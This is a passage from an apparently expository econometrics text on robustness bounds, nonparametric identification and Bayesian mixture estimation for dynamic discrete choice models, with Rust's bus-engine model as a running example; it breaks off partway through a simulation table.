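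Christensen and Connault suggest looking at the distributions that produce the bounds. At r = 0.01, the distribution functions of the shock difference are almost indistinguishable from the logistic. At larger radii, the distribution that produces the upper bound concentrates more and more probability in the centre, while the one that produces the lower bound is less distorted. A researcher who finds this concentration implausible can add a smoothness restriction, but Christensen and Connault warn that any narrowing of the bounds would then come from the restriction and not from the structure of the model.

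The concentration behind the upper bound comes partly from a correlation between the two shocks, which a plot of their difference cannot show. At r = 1, the shocks to keeping and replacing an engine have a correlation of 0.62. Each shock still has the Gumbel variance, but the variance of their difference is only 38% of its logistic value. Fixing each shock's variance therefore does not fix the scale of the difference, on which Zurcher's choices depend. This is another reason to express welfare in dollars.

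A further measure is how far the logit model's predicted choice probabilities miss the data when the model uses the cost parameters behind a bound. At r = 0.01, the largest miss is 1.0 percentage point for the lower bound and 1.4 for the upper bound. At r = 1, the largest misses are 4.4 and 34.6 points. Even 1.4 points is a lot for bus engines. An engine that advances 0.62 intervals a month takes about 65 months to reach 200,000 miles, so replacing it at that mileage corresponds to an average replacement probability of about 1.5% a month.

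The choice of penalty matters less than the radius. In the published supplement, Christensen and Connault report that chi-squared neighbourhoods give bounds on the bus subsidy that are between 4% narrower and 1% wider than those from hybrid neighbourhoods. A stricter penalty that grows with the fourth power of m narrows the bounds by 10% to 30% for radii up to 1.

The researcher can report the smallest radius r at which a conclusion fails, and readers can then decide whether distributions that far from logit are plausible. But r is not a probability, so we can't attach a confidence level to the range at, say, r = 0.1.

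### Why small changes can mislead about large ones

Solving the full problem at many radii takes work, so it is tempting to measure only the effect of a very small departure from logit. In the supplement, Christensen and Connault define such a local measure:

s = limit of (upper bound − lower bound)² / (4r), as r falls to zero

For small r, the bounds are then approximately

logit value ± √(rs)

The researcher can compute s without solving the model under any other distribution. She calculates the influence function, which is how much the counterfactual changes when a little more probability goes to each value of the shocks, after adjusting θ so that the model's equations still hold. For neighbourhoods based on the chi-squared divergence, s is twice the average of the squared influence function.

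The square root arises because the penalty is almost flat around m = 1, so doubling a small change to the distribution roughly quadruples its divergence. The bounds therefore widen as much between r = 0 and r = 0.01 as between r = 0.01 and r = 0.04. A steep start is normal in this kind of analysis and does not by itself show that a conclusion is fragile.

The firm that may leave its market provides a small example. Suppose its shock difference has mean zero and the logistic variance, and measure divergence on that difference. The influence function then gives

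u ≈ 0.010 ± 0.49√r

At r = 0.0004, the firm's payoff can be zero. At r = 0.01, it ranges from −0.04 to 0.06. Normal shocks are about that far from logit and raise the payoff by 0.025, but the worst distribution at the same distance moves it by twice as much. Trying a few familiar distributions can therefore understate the sensitivity.

The formula is symmetric because any small change in the distribution has an opposite, which shifts the same probability the other way and moves the counterfactual by the same amount in the other direction. Large changes have no such opposites, since a density can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero, and the counterfactual need not respond to them in proportion. With the variance fixed in this way, the firm's full identified set runs from −0.60 to 0.27, so the payoff can fall more than twice as far as it can rise, an asymmetry that s does not capture.

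The same problem arises with the bus subsidy. Calculating s from the bounds at r = 0.01 gives approximate bounds of 73 ± 304√r. At r = 0.1, these run from −23 to 169, compared with about 12 to 139 in the full calculation. At r = 1, they run from −231 to 377. The negative values are impossible, because a subsidy cannot leave Zurcher worse off when he could always keep his old policy and pay less.

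In models like these, the data do not identify the shock distribution, so a large departure from logit could remain undetected in a sample of any size. Christensen and Connault therefore reject, for these models, the argument that more data would expose a large error. Other work on local sensitivity uses that argument to justify assuming that the error in the model shrinks as the sample grows. The local measure is still useful as a quick first check, especially if it shows that a conclusion fails at a very small radius.

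### When hidden conditions persist over time

All these bounds assume that shocks are independent from one period to the next, which would be wrong if Zurcher knew about a slow leak.

Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, studies this kind of error in models where a hidden variable, such as the unobserved quality of the cars on sale, carries over from one period to the next. Economists usually assume that this variable follows a first-order autoregression, in which next period's value is a fixed fraction of today's plus random noise. Chen takes this process as the reference and varies how the variable moves over time.

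He changes how long a variable tends to keep its value, but not how often it takes each value. Suppose the cars on sale are good half the time and bad half the time, and quality stays the same from one year to the next with probability 0.8. Raising that probability to 0.9 doubles the average length of a good spell from 5 years to 10, but quality is still good half the time. A researcher who saw quality in only one year could not tell the two processes apart, but the difference would matter to a buyer deciding whether to wait for better cars.

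Chen's neighbourhood contains joint distributions of today's and next period's hidden values that lie within a Kullback–Leibler radius of the reference. In the example, the move from 0.8 to 0.9 has a divergence of 0.037. Both values must also keep the reference's long-run distribution, which keeps the process stationary, though an extension lets that distribution vary. For models with a final period, he instead requires that only the latest hidden value matter for the next one, and he fixes the distribution in the last period.

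These conditions make the dual harder to solve than Christensen and Connault's. A continuous hidden variable requires a restriction at every possible value, and the continuation value depends on that variable, so the dual still has infinitely many unknowns. Chen makes it manageable by writing the search as an entropic optimal transport problem, which is the problem of finding the best joint distribution with two given marginals and a penalty on divergence. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves such problems by alternately rescaling the joint distribution to match each marginal until it matches both.

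His first application is a model of demand for new cars in three countries. The table gives the largest deviations from the reference for the price elasticity and for the consumer surplus from an additional $3,000 subsidy on electric vehicles.

| Country | Price elasticity | Surplus from subsidy | Smallest surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 15.24% | 102.75% | $309 million |
| United Kingdom | between the other two | 25.17% | $2,584 million |
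| France | 6.20% | 24.73% | $1,243 million |

The German surplus stays positive even in the worst case, so the deviation of 102.75% must be an increase, since a fall of that size would make the surplus negative. A government can therefore tell that German buyers benefit, but not whether the benefit exceeds the cost of the subsidy.

The second application concerns taxi drivers in New York City, where the hidden variable is a market-wide shock to the supply of taxis. Chen finds that the Frisch elasticity, which measures how much more people work when their pay is temporarily higher, deviates from the reference by up to 76.83% for weekday drivers and 42.84% for weekend drivers. He first estimates the drivers' utilities with a method that assumes nothing about the distribution of the hidden shock, then varies how the shock persists. The deviations are therefore this large even though the utilities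 do not depend on the assumption he relaxes. In the marriage application, by contrast, most of the sensitivity came from estimating the preferences.

The two methods relax different assumptions, so their percentages are not comparable. Christensen and Connault vary the shape of the shocks within a period, including any correlation between actions, but keep the shocks independent over time. Chen's main analysis varies the dependence over time but holds the long-run distribution of the hidden variable fixed. A narrow range from one method is no evidence that the other would give one too. For Zurcher, Rust's test rejected conditional independence for the newer buses, so analyzing dependence over time would be at least as relevant as analyzing the Gumbel shape.

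## Assumptions that restore a single answer

A researcher who wants one answer without choosing F has to learn F from the choices themselves. In a static model it is easy to see how. Suppose workers on an online platform decide whether to accept a task that pays z dollars, and the utility difference between accepting and declining is h + z, where h is an unknown constant. The share who accept is

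p(z) = F(h + z)

Utility is measured in dollars, so each extra dollar of wages moves the cut-off by one unit. If 30% of workers accept at $10 and 45% at $12, then 15% of the shock differences lie between two cut-offs that are 2 units apart. Repeating this comparison at every wage gives the whole of F, the distribution of shock differences. The acceptance curve is also the distribution function of workers' reservation wages, whose average is −h because F has mean zero.

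The argument works only if the wage enters utility in a known way, is independent of the shocks, and varies continuously over a range that includes everyone's reservation wage. Independence would fail if employers paid more for unpleasant tasks.

### What static choices reveal

Manski's maximum score method (1975) needs weaker assumptions but identifies less. In his 1985 two-action version, the utility difference is a weighted sum of observed variables, and the median of the shock difference is zero in every observed state. As shown earlier, the more popular action then has the higher utility, whatever the spread and shape of the shocks in each state. The method picks the weights that correctly predict the most choices. If one variable varies continuously over the whole real line, the data identify the weights up to scale.

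The method provides no information about F beyond the assumed median. It also converges slowly. Its error shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

Matzkin (1992) recovers both F and the utility difference without assuming a weighted sum. She requires the shocks to be independent of the observed variables and uses economic theory to restrict the utility function. One such restriction is that a firm's costs double when all its input prices double. The researcher sets the cost at one list of prices to 1, then scales that list up and down. The cost changes in the same proportion, so the choice probabilities trace out F over the range that the cost covers. At any other list of prices, F⁻¹ converts the choice probability into a cost.

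### Why forward-looking choices are harder

Dynamic models pose a problem because a permanent change in payoff can move the cut-off by more than the change itself. For the firm that may leave its market, a bonus of 0.01 units paid only this period moves the cut-off by 0.01. A permanent rise of 0.01 moves it by about 0.069, since a firm that stays will also collect the extra payoff later. The multiplier is 1/(0.05 + 0.95 × exit rate), so it changes as the exit rate responds to the payoff.

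Blevins (2014), in *Nonparametric identification of dynamic decision processes with discrete and continuous choices*, makes the same point about variables that affect the payoff of only one action. In a static model, changing such a variable changes only that action's value, but in a dynamic model the variable may also predict future payoffs, including those of other actions, so changing it can change both actions' lifetime values.

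Economists have found three ways to get a single answer. They can start from a last period, use a variable whose effect does not last, or use continuous variation in the observed state to work out the effect of later choices.

### Starting from the last period

In *Another Look at the Identification of Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2007, published in 2010), Aguirregabiria studies models in which preferences, transition probabilities and the shock distribution are all nonparametric, and applies the results to retirement. Buchholz and colleagues explain that his argument for recovering utilities and the shock distribution together relies on a final decision period. Blevins adds that the argument uses data on a continuous outcome, such as a firm's revenue.

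The final period helps because nothing follows it. The choice is static, so a static argument can recover F and the final utility difference. If the researcher also knows the payoff of action 0, the expected value of entering the last period is

Q = u₀ + e + pδ

where p, δ and e are the choice probability, quantile and truncated mean in the last period. One period earlier,

F⁻¹(p) = u₁ − u₀ + β(G₁ − G₀)Q

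If F is the same in both periods, only u₁ − u₀ is unknown, so the researcher can solve for it and move back another period.

The method requires a final decision period, so it does not apply to Zurcher, whose problem has no last month. Even when a mandatory retirement age provides a final period, the researcher needs data on people making their last decision. People still working at that age may also differ from others in ways the researcher cannot observe, in which case their shocks would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

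### Variables whose effect does not last

Le-Yu Chen (2017) does not need a final period. Buchholz and colleagues describe his key premise as an exclusion restriction: some observed variables affect current utility but not what the decision-maker believes about future utilities. Let z be such a variable, and write x for the rest of the observed state. If z adds directly to the utility difference, then

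v₁ − v₀ = z + u₁(x) − u₀(x) + β × (difference in expected Q)

Because the last term depends only on x, varying z while holding x fixed traces out F, as in the static wage example. For the same reason, Chen's estimators resemble those for static choice. If z has an unknown coefficient, that coefficient can serve as the unit of utility.

A one-day bonus for taxi drivers might qualify. The price of bus engines would not, because a high price this month usually means a high price next month, which changes the value of waiting.

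Blevins uses a pair of such variables, one for each action. His Theorem 4 covers two discrete actions and requires that

- each variable affects the payoff of its own action only;
- both are independent of the shocks, given the other state variables;
- their current values do not help to predict their next values, given those other variables and the decision-maker's choices;
- the median shock difference is zero, given the other state variables;
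- the researcher knows β and has some prior information about payoffs.

Under these conditions, the researcher can vary the two lifetime values separately, and the values are equal wherever the choice probability is one half. The data identify F at every value that the difference in lifetime values takes. F can depend on the other state variables, which Buchholz and colleagues' main result does not allow.

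The condition on prediction is hard to meet. In one of Blevins's examples, a water utility first chooses between a flat rate and metered pricing and then sets the price. He uses the number of customers connected to the network for a different step of his argument, but that number could not be used in Theorem 4 because it will be almost the same next year. Blevins proposes no estimator, so his result has no convergence rate, and he notes that nonparametric estimation of such models is often impractical.

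### Continuous states without exclusion restrictions

Persistent variables can also identify F if they vary continuously. Suppose there are many markets like the one in the exit example, with the same shock distribution but payoffs that differ permanently by known amounts. The exit rate is 10% in one market and 1.2% in another where the payoff is 0.2 units higher. The multiplier depends only on the exit rate, which falls from 10% to 1.2% as the payoff rises, so the two cut-offs must be between 1.38 and 3.26 units apart.

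Adding a market halfway between, with an exit rate of 4.5%, narrows the range to 1.77–2.71. Ten equal steps would leave a range 0.19 wide. With a continuum of markets, the researcher knows the multiplier at every payoff and can add up the steps to get a single value, 2.22. The researcher does not need to know that logistic shocks generated these exit rates. The result fixes only the distance between cut-offs. Whether firms in the first market cover their costs still depends on shocks beyond the observed range.

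Buchholz and colleagues extend this logic to a general model with two actions. The payoff of each action is a weighted sum of finitely many known functions of the observed state, with unknown weights θ. They assume that β is known and that the shocks are fully independent of the observed state, and they require the choice probabilities to take every value in an interval. They do not require any variable to be excluded from payoffs or beliefs.

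Their starting point is an equation for the cut-off. The truncated mean e is also the average shock that the decision-maker collects in a period by choosing the better action. The cut-off must equal the difference in discounted payoffs after the two actions, plus the difference in the discounted shocks collected later:

F⁻¹(p(x)) = φ(x)·θ + Σ βˢ { E[e(xₛ) | x, 1] − E[e(xₛ) | x, 0] }, summing over s = 1, 2, …

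Here xₛ is the observed state s periods ahead, and φ(x) contains the differences between the two actions in current and expected future payoff variables. The researcher can compute φ(x) from the data because it depends on how people behave later, not on why they behave that way.

The remaining unknown, e, is the area under the quantile function F⁻¹ from p to 1. The part of that area above the highest observed choice probability is the same in every state, so it cancels when we compare the two actions, leaving only the quantiles within the observed range.

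Next, Buchholz and colleagues average the equation over all states that share the same choice probability p:

F⁻¹(p) = φ̄(p)·θ + β ∫ F⁻¹(t) Π(t, p) dt

The integral runs over the observed range of choice probabilities, and φ̄(p) is the average of φ(x). The weight Π(t, p), which can be recovered from the data, is the difference between how often later choice probabilities fall below t after action 1 and how often they do so after action 0, with later periods discounted.

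This equation is recursive in the same sense as the Bellman equation, since it expresses each quantile through the other quantiles. It has a unique solution if β² times the double integral of Π² is below one. The condition requires β to be far enough from 1, though Buchholz and colleagues report no convergence problems even at β = 0.99. The solution is proportional to the weights:

F⁻¹(p) = B(p)·θ

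where the researcher computes B from the data.

The last step is to find θ. Putting this solution back into the original equation gives F⁻¹(p(x)) = m(x)·θ, where m(x) is again computable. The dynamic model now looks like a static one with m(x) in place of the payoff variables. Two states x and x′ with the same choice probability must have the same cut-off, so

m(x)·θ = m(x′)·θ

When there are two weights, one such pair of states gives the ratio of the weights as long as m(x) and m(x′) differ. Manski used the same comparison for static choices in 1988.

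Buchholz and colleagues also give B(p(x)) as an alternative formula for m(x), and the estimator in the September 2019 version of their paper uses it. That formula cannot identify θ because it gives the same m to any two states with the same choice probability, so the comparison holds for every θ. Identifying θ requires the formula obtained by substituting the solution back into the original equation.

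For the same reason, the utilities cannot be point identified when there are finitely many states and the shocks have continuous support. The quantiles between neighbouring choice probabilities are unknown, so the areas and the utilities that depend on them are uncertain. This uncertainty disappears as the gaps between the choice probabilities close.

#### What the method leaves undetermined

Getting a single answer requires normalizing both location and scale. A constant in the payoffs is indistinguishable from a shift in the shocks, so the method cannot recover Rust's replacement cost. It recovers only the ratios of the other weights and the shape of F within the observed range of choice probabilities. For the simulated buses, most of F would remain unknown even if mileage were continuous, because replacement probabilities never exceed 14%.

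To separate the weights, the researcher must observe different combinations of payoff variables that lead to the same choice probability. Buchholz and colleagues point out that this is impossible in Rust's model if every payoff variable is a function of mileage alone, such as mileage and its square.

An earlier version of the paper, from November 2018, suggests that the shocks could depend on some state variables if the researcher repeats the whole procedure at each value of those variables. The remaining variables would have to be independent of the shocks and supply all the variation.

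#### Simulation evidence and convergence rates

Under further smoothness conditions, Buchholz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of θ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, the same rate as in a fully parametric model. The estimated quantile function converges more slowly.

They simulated a model with β = 0.9 and two state variables that grow until the decision-maker takes action 1, which resets them. Both weights are 0.5. The table gives average estimates from 150 simulated samples of 4,000 observations, with standard deviations in brackets. The mixtures combine two Gumbel distributions with different centres.

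| Shocks | Method with unknown F | Maximum likelihood assuming logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.495 (0.058), 0.498 (0.058) | 0.502 (0.031), 0.502 (0.029) |
| First mixture | 0.498 (0.073), 0.491 (0.076) | 0.215 (0.020), 0.193 (0.013) |
| Second mixture | 0.497 (0.073), 0.492 (0.074) | 0.226 (0.018), 0.188 (0.010) |

When the shocks are Gumbel, estimating without that assumption roughly doubles the standard deviation of the estimates, equivalent to discarding about three quarters of the data. When the shocks follow a mixture distribution instead, the logit estimates fall by more than half. Much of that fall is a change of unit, because the mixtures are more spread out than the Gumbel distribution that logit assumes, whereas the other method is given the true scale. The ratio of the two logit estimates, which does not depend on the unit, is 1.11 for the first mixture and 1.20 for the second,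 against a true ratio of 1.

The evidence for the new estimator is weaker than it appears in the table. The estimator's published description uses the problematic formula B(p(x)). The true weights in the simulation are also equal, so the simulation would not reveal a bias towards equal weights. A replication with unequal weights would be more informative.

### When people also choose an amount

Many decisions combine a discrete choice with a continuous one, such as whether to work and how much to spend. The amount spent provides information that a yes-or-no choice lacks. Blevins assumes that people make the discrete choice first, then learn a second shock and choose the amount. If the amount always rises with that shock, ranking otherwise similar people by the amount they choose also ranks them by the shock.

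Bruneel-Zupanc (2025), in *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models*, objects that this timing assumes away a selection problem. People with an unusually strong desire to spend may decide to work for that reason, so workers' spending does not show what non-workers would spend if they worked. In his model, people choose whether to work and how much to spend at the same time, knowing both shocks.

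To correct for selection, he uses last period's discrete choice as an instrument. If changing jobs or leaving work is costly, last period's choice affects whether someone works now. He assumes that it has no separate effect on spending once the researcher accounts for current work, observed characteristics and lasting differences between people. Let r be the rank of a person's spending shock, from 0 to 1, and let c₀(r) and c₁(r) be what that person would spend without and with work. For each past choice w,

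r = Pr(not working, spending ≤ c₀(r) | w) + Pr(working, spending ≤ c₁(r) | w)

The two possible values of w give two equations for the two unknown spending functions. Bruneel-Zupanc then recovers payoffs from the conditions for optimal spending. He needs more than six observations per person to identify the lasting differences between people.

This method gives a single answer for only part of the model. It point identifies the payoff functions linked to spending, but not the distribution of the discrete-choice shock, and it cannot separate switching costs from that shock. Predicting how many people would work after a tax change would therefore require further assumptions. The method also fails if one option leaves no amount to choose. For example, an investor who decides not to invest always invests zero.

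Schiraldi and Levy, in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models, with an Application to Consumption-Savings-Retirement*, show that a continuous choice can also identify the discount factor, which discrete choices alone do not. According to Bruneel-Zupanc, their argument requires a variable that makes some discrete choices almost certain. Past retirement does this when nobody returns to work, but few other variables do.

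### Taste shocks and the cost of information

Every result so far assumes that people know their own shocks. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, drops that assumption in a static setting. A worker offered four dollars to transcribe an interview may not know how hard she would find the recording. She can find out more before deciding, but the model then subtracts from her utility an amount proportional to the information she acquires, measured by Shannon mutual information.

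Differences in taste and incomplete learning now both cause unexplained variation in choices. Wang separates them with two observed variables. One, such as the wage, changes the payoff at an unknown constant rate γ. The other, such as the clarity of the task description, changes the unit cost of information κ but not the payoff. Taste shocks are independent of both variables.

For given κ, treat the acceptance curve as the distribution function of a switching wage. Let V be the variance of that wage, and let C be its covariance with the log-odds of acceptance at that wage. With the variance of taste shocks normalized to one, Wang shows that

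γ²V + 2γκC = 1

With free information, κ = 0 and V = 1/γ². Costly information makes V smaller. A researcher who assumes workers are fully informed would therefore conclude that their tastes are more alike than they are.

Wang assumes that information costs come arbitrarily close to zero for some task descriptions. The largest variance across descriptions gives γ, and the equation then gives κ for every other description. The switching wage also determines the distribution of the sum of the taste shock and an independent logistic variable of known scale. Deconvolution removes the logistic variable and leaves the distribution of the taste shock.

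He applies the model to tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. At the original rewards, the average probability of taking a task is 2.62% at the estimated information costs, 8.90% if those costs are halved, and 12.87% with full information. Across these three cases, the wage elasticity over a doubling of rewards falls from 0.287 to 0.068 to 0.037. Better descriptions would thus attract more workers but make them less responsive to pay.

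The logistic variable comes from the Shannon cost function, not from an assumption about tastes. When information is costly, the same function lets Wang extend the acceptance curve beyond the wages he observes. He does not restrict the distribution of tastes, but he does assume a specific form for the cost of learning.

### Which premises a researcher can check

Assumptions about observed variables are the easiest to check. A researcher can see how much of the range from 0 to 1 the choice probabilities cover, and can use estimates to judge whether Buchholz and colleagues' recursion has a unique solution. She can test Blevins's condition on prediction by regressing next period's variables on this period's. With Bruneel-Zupanc's method, she can test whether past choices are a relevant instrument and whether people make the discrete choice before learning the second shock.

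Continuity is hard to verify because any sample contains finitely many states, so the researcher has to assume that choice probabilities change smoothly between them. This assumption is reasonable when the observed states are close together, as odometer readings are, but less reasonable when a few market sizes are used to represent a continuous range.

Other assumptions concern payoffs or shocks that nobody observes. The choices don't directly show that last year's job has no separate effect on spending, or that a bonus is unrelated to how tiring the work is. Buchholz and colleagues' equation for states with equal choice probabilities offers a joint test, because the same θ must satisfy it for every pair of such states. If the test fails, the payoff formula could be wrong, the shocks could depend on the state, or β could be wrong.

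Wang's claim that the cost of information is near zero for some tasks is also difficult to check. His estimates are close to zero for descriptions that state both what the work is and how much there is. That is plausible, but his identification proof uses the near-zero cost to determine γ, so the estimates are not independent evidence that the cost is near zero. Experiments that vary what people know beforehand could test the Shannon cost function itself, using restrictions that Caplin and co-authors derived in 2022.

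Replacing logit with one of these assumptions is an improvement when researchers know from outside the data that the assumption holds. If a platform sets bonuses at random, for example, its researchers know that the bonuses are independent of workers' shocks, but nobody knows that the shocks are Gumbel. For the Madison buses, the most promising variable may be temporary crowding in the workshop, which Rust left among the shocks. If Zurcher's diary had recorded the mechanics' spare hours, researchers could have used them to identify part of F.

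## Estimation from finite data and with more than two actions

Computing the identified sets described so far requires knowing the choice probabilities exactly, and many of the sets apply only to two actions. In practice, researchers have to estimate choice probabilities from a sample, and people often have more than two options. For example, a sick employee who decides both whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor has four possible actions.

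### Why a third action makes the problem harder

With two actions, F is the distribution of a single shock difference, and each observed state has one cut-off on a line. With three actions, choices depend on two shock differences, ε(0) − ε(1) and ε(0) − ε(2), so F is their joint distribution, and each state divides a plane into three regions, one for each action.

With more than two actions, correlation between shocks also matters. Scheid and colleagues give the standard example of a commuter who takes a car half the time and a blue bus half the time. The city then adds an otherwise identical red bus. The logit formula assumes independent shocks, so it gives each option a probability of one third, and bus travel rises from a half to two thirds. We would expect the two buses to split the original half instead, because anything that makes one attractive also makes the other attractive.

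*Semiparametric Identification of Dynamic Multinomial Choice Models* (Norets, 2011) extends the two-action conditions to any number of actions. Overlaying the regions for all the states cuts the plane into smaller pieces. A suitable F exists if each piece can be assigned a positive probability and an average shock that lies inside it, so that the pieces add up to the right choice probabilities and overall mean. Lemma 4 likewise required the average shock between two neighbouring cut-offs to lie between them.

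In the two-action model, the probability of each piece is the difference between two neighbouring choice probabilities, so it can be calculated from the data. With three actions, there are generally too few choice probabilities to determine the probability of every piece. Two states generally create six pieces, which leaves five unknown probabilities because the six must add up to one, but the choice probabilities provide only four numbers. With 90 states, there are generally 4,186 pieces and only 180 choice probabilities.

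This rules out linear programming, because the boundaries of the pieces depend on the unknown differences in lifetime value, and the conditions multiply these differences by the unknown probabilities. Norets points out that checking such a system is NP-hard, so no known method can handle every large case in a reasonable time. Fixing the value differences makes the conditions linear again, so Norets proposes a random search over those differences with a linear program at each step. He left applications for later work. Norets and Shimizu consider the two-action method computationally infeasible for the four-action model they study.

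The problem is much easier if the researcher knows F. Hotz and Miller proved in 1993 that the choice probabilities in a state then determine all the differences in lifetime value there. Chiong, Galichon and Shum (2016) recover these differences using convex duality. For a list v of lifetime values, let W(v) be the expected maximum of v(a) + ε(a). This function is convex, and its derivative with respect to v(a) is the probability of choosing action a. The values behind the observed probabilities p(a) therefore minimize W(v) − Σ p(a)v(a), with one value set to zero because only differences matter. The minimum is the average shock that the decision-maker receives from the chosen action, which equals −Σ p(a) log p(a) under the logit assumption. For other distributions, the researcher can average over simulated shocks, which turns the minimization into a linear program. The calculation works for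 any F the researcher chooses but does not help with that choice.

### Building the shock distribution from Gumbel components

Norets and Shimizu avoid the pieces by writing F as a mixture of Gumbel distributions. In each period, component k applies with probability ω(k), and the shock to action a is then a Gumbel draw with centre μ(k, a) and scale σ(k). The shocks to different actions are independent within a component but can be correlated in the mixture. For instance, if the same components have high centres for the red bus and the blue bus, the two buses tend to be attractive at the same time.

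The logit formulas hold within each component, so the researcher only has to average them. Write

L(k, x) = log Σ exp{ [v(j, x) + μ(k, j)] / σ(k) }, summing over actions j

Then, summing over components,

Pr(a | x) = Σ ω(k) exp{ [v(a, x) + μ(k, a)] / σ(k) − L(k, x) }

Q(x) = Σ ω(k) σ(k) L(k, x)

At the mileage discussed earlier, keeping an engine has a lifetime value of 0 and replacing it has a value of −4. If the shocks have a scale of 0.5 in half of all months and 1.32 in the other half, their overall variance is still the usual Gumbel variance, but the replacement probability is 2.3%, compared with 1.8% under logit. The expected value of having the choice rises from 0.018 to 0.031 because large shocks are more common.

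For estimation, Norets and Shimizu use a version with one shock fewer. Only differences between shocks affect choices, so they set the shock to action 0 to zero. Let A(k, x) be the same log-sum as L(k, x) but without action 0, and let

b(k, x) = v(0, x) / σ(k) + γ − A(k, x)

where γ is Euler's constant. The formulas become

Pr(0 | x) = Σ ω(k) exp{ −exp[ −b(k, x) ] }

Q(x) = Σ ω(k) σ(k) { A(k, x) + E₁( exp[ −b(k, x) ] ) }

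Here E₁(z) is the integral of exp(−t)/t from z to infinity, a standard function that computers evaluate quickly. Within each component, the other actions share the remaining probability in logit proportions.

In this version, the mixture needs several components even to approximate the logit model. With two actions, a single component would give the shock difference a mirror-image Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, whereas the logit model requires a logistic distribution, which is symmetric.

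### How many components are enough

When there are finitely many observed states, a finite mixture can exactly reproduce the choice probabilities implied by any F with a positive density and finite means. Norets and Shimizu prove this using the pieces from Norets's construction. They keep each piece's true probability and average shock, and place very narrow Gumbel components around that average, as many per piece as there are actions. In the bus model, 90 cut-offs divide the line into 91 intervals, and two components in each make 182.

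Researchers use far fewer in practice, so they also need to know how good the approximation is. Norets and Shimizu show that a mixture can come arbitrarily close to any F with a smooth density and finite means. They measure closeness by the difference between the two densities, with extra weight on large shocks because expected maxima depend on the tails, as in the exit example.

Norets and Shimizu also bound the resulting error in Q. The bound grows roughly with the square of 1/(1 − β), so when β is close to 1 it is very loose and cannot guarantee that a small mixture is accurate. But they report that a small number of components works well enough in practice.

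### Fitting the mixture to data

Norets and Shimizu estimate the model with Bayesian methods. The researcher begins with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible utilities and shock distributions before she sees the data. She then combines the prior with the likelihood of the observed choices to get the posterior, which gives the updated probabilities.

The number of components is unknown, so it also gets a prior. In their applications, this prior is proportional to exp{ −0.05 m (log m)⁵ } for m components. It gives one and two components a probability of about 31% each, and more than five components about 0.1%. The prior allows the 182 components of the exact match, but makes them extremely unlikely unless the data strongly favour them.

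Markov chain Monte Carlo explores the posterior with a random walk that visits each region of parameter values in proportion to its posterior probability. Each round first proposes adding or removing one mixture component, with equal probability, and is more likely to accept the change if it raises the product of prior and likelihood. The round then updates the utilities and the mixture's weights, centres and scales, using the derivatives of the likelihood to guide the move. Every new set of values requires solving the Bellman equation. Solving it once takes about as much computation as in the logit model, but the random walk requires many more solutions than maximum likelihood does.

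The researcher still has to fix the unit of utility. During the walk, Norets and Shimizu hold the intercepts and one other utility coefficient at their logit estimates and leave the location and scale of the shocks free. Afterwards they convert the results to the log 2 convention. The procedure is harmless as long as the fixed coefficient has the right sign.

They checked the method on the simulated bus model, where linear programming had already given the identified set for the two cost parameters. Instead of drawing a random sample, they set the choice frequencies equal to the exact choice probabilities, first as if there were 3 observations at each mileage and then as if there were 10. Many prior draws lay outside the identified set, but the posterior draws concentrated more on it as the number of observations rose. Over 500,000 steps, the walk crossed the set repeatedly.

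This is good evidence that the algorithm works, but the test was favourable in that Norets and Shimizu had tuned the prior to cover a large region that included the identified set. With more than two actions, the researcher has no separately computed set to guide that tuning.

### What a larger sample cannot settle

The likelihood depends on utilities and F only through the choice probabilities they imply. If two combinations of utilities and F imply the same choice probabilities, they have the same likelihood in any sample, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities.

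Suppose a researcher studying the firm that leaves its market 10% of the time considers logistic, normal and Laplace shocks equally likely, whatever the exit rate turns out to be. However many firms she observes, she will still consider the three shapes equally likely, because they fit equally well. Logistic and normal shocks imply that the firm covers its running costs, so she reports a probability of two thirds that it does. A colleague who initially gave Laplace shocks a probability of 80% will report 20%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and observing more firms will not bring their probabilities closer together.

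Norets and Shimizu prove the general version of the first part. As the sample grows, the posterior concentrates on the set of utilities and shock distributions that imply the true choice probabilities. Under continuity conditions, the posterior within that set converges to the prior conditional on those probabilities. They cannot describe this conditional prior explicitly, because the choice probabilities depend on F through the solution of the Bellman equation. Their results suggest only that it does not rule out the true values.

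This affects how we should read a credible interval, the range that contains a quantity with, say, 95% posterior probability. A 95% confidence interval instead comes from a procedure that covers the truth in at least 95% of repeated samples. In large samples the two usually agree if the quantity is point identified, but not if it is only set identified. Norets and Tang explain that with a prior that is uniform over the identified set, a 95% credible set eventually leaves out about 5% of the identified set, possibly including the true value. A classical 95% confidence set typically includes the whole identified set.

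### Intervals for the whole identified set

The two approaches agree again if the researcher estimates the identified set instead of a single value inside it. Norets and Tang describe a method for doing this, and Norets and Shimizu use it for any number of actions. The researcher finds a region that contains the true choice probabilities with 95% probability. For each list of choice probabilities in that region, she computes the identified set for the quantity of interest, and then takes the union of these sets.

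If the region contains the true choice probabilities, the union contains the true identified set and therefore the true value. In large samples, the union contains the true value with at least 95% probability in both the Bayesian and the classical sense. The relative prior weight of different values inside the identified set no longer matters. The result may be wider than necessary, because the region is not tailored to the quantity the researcher wants to bound.

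To approximate the union without a separate search, Norets and Shimizu keep the simulated draws whose choice probabilities lie in the 95% region and report the smallest and largest values of the quantity among those draws.

### A simulated study of medical care

Norets and Shimizu tried their method on a simplified version of Gilleskie's (1998) model of illness. An employee who falls ill chooses among the four options described earlier in each of up to eight periods. The observed state is the current period of the illness and the numbers of doctor visits and absences so far. Income is 100 per period, a visit costs 15, and sick pay covers part of the income lost through absence. Visits and absences also change the chance of recovery.

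They simulated 100 people over 8 periods, with shocks from a mixture of two Gumbel components. One component, which applies 56% of the time, has almost six times the scale of the other. They then estimated the utilities and predicted the expected number of doctor visits if visits were free. They repeated the exercise with Gumbel shocks, for which logit is the correct model.

| Simulated shocks and price | True visits | Logit estimate and 95% interval | Mixture estimate and 95% credible interval | 95% interval for the identified set |
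|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, current price | 1.49 | 1.35 (1.15 to 1.55) | 1.37 (1.17 to 1.58) | 0.99 to 1.84 |
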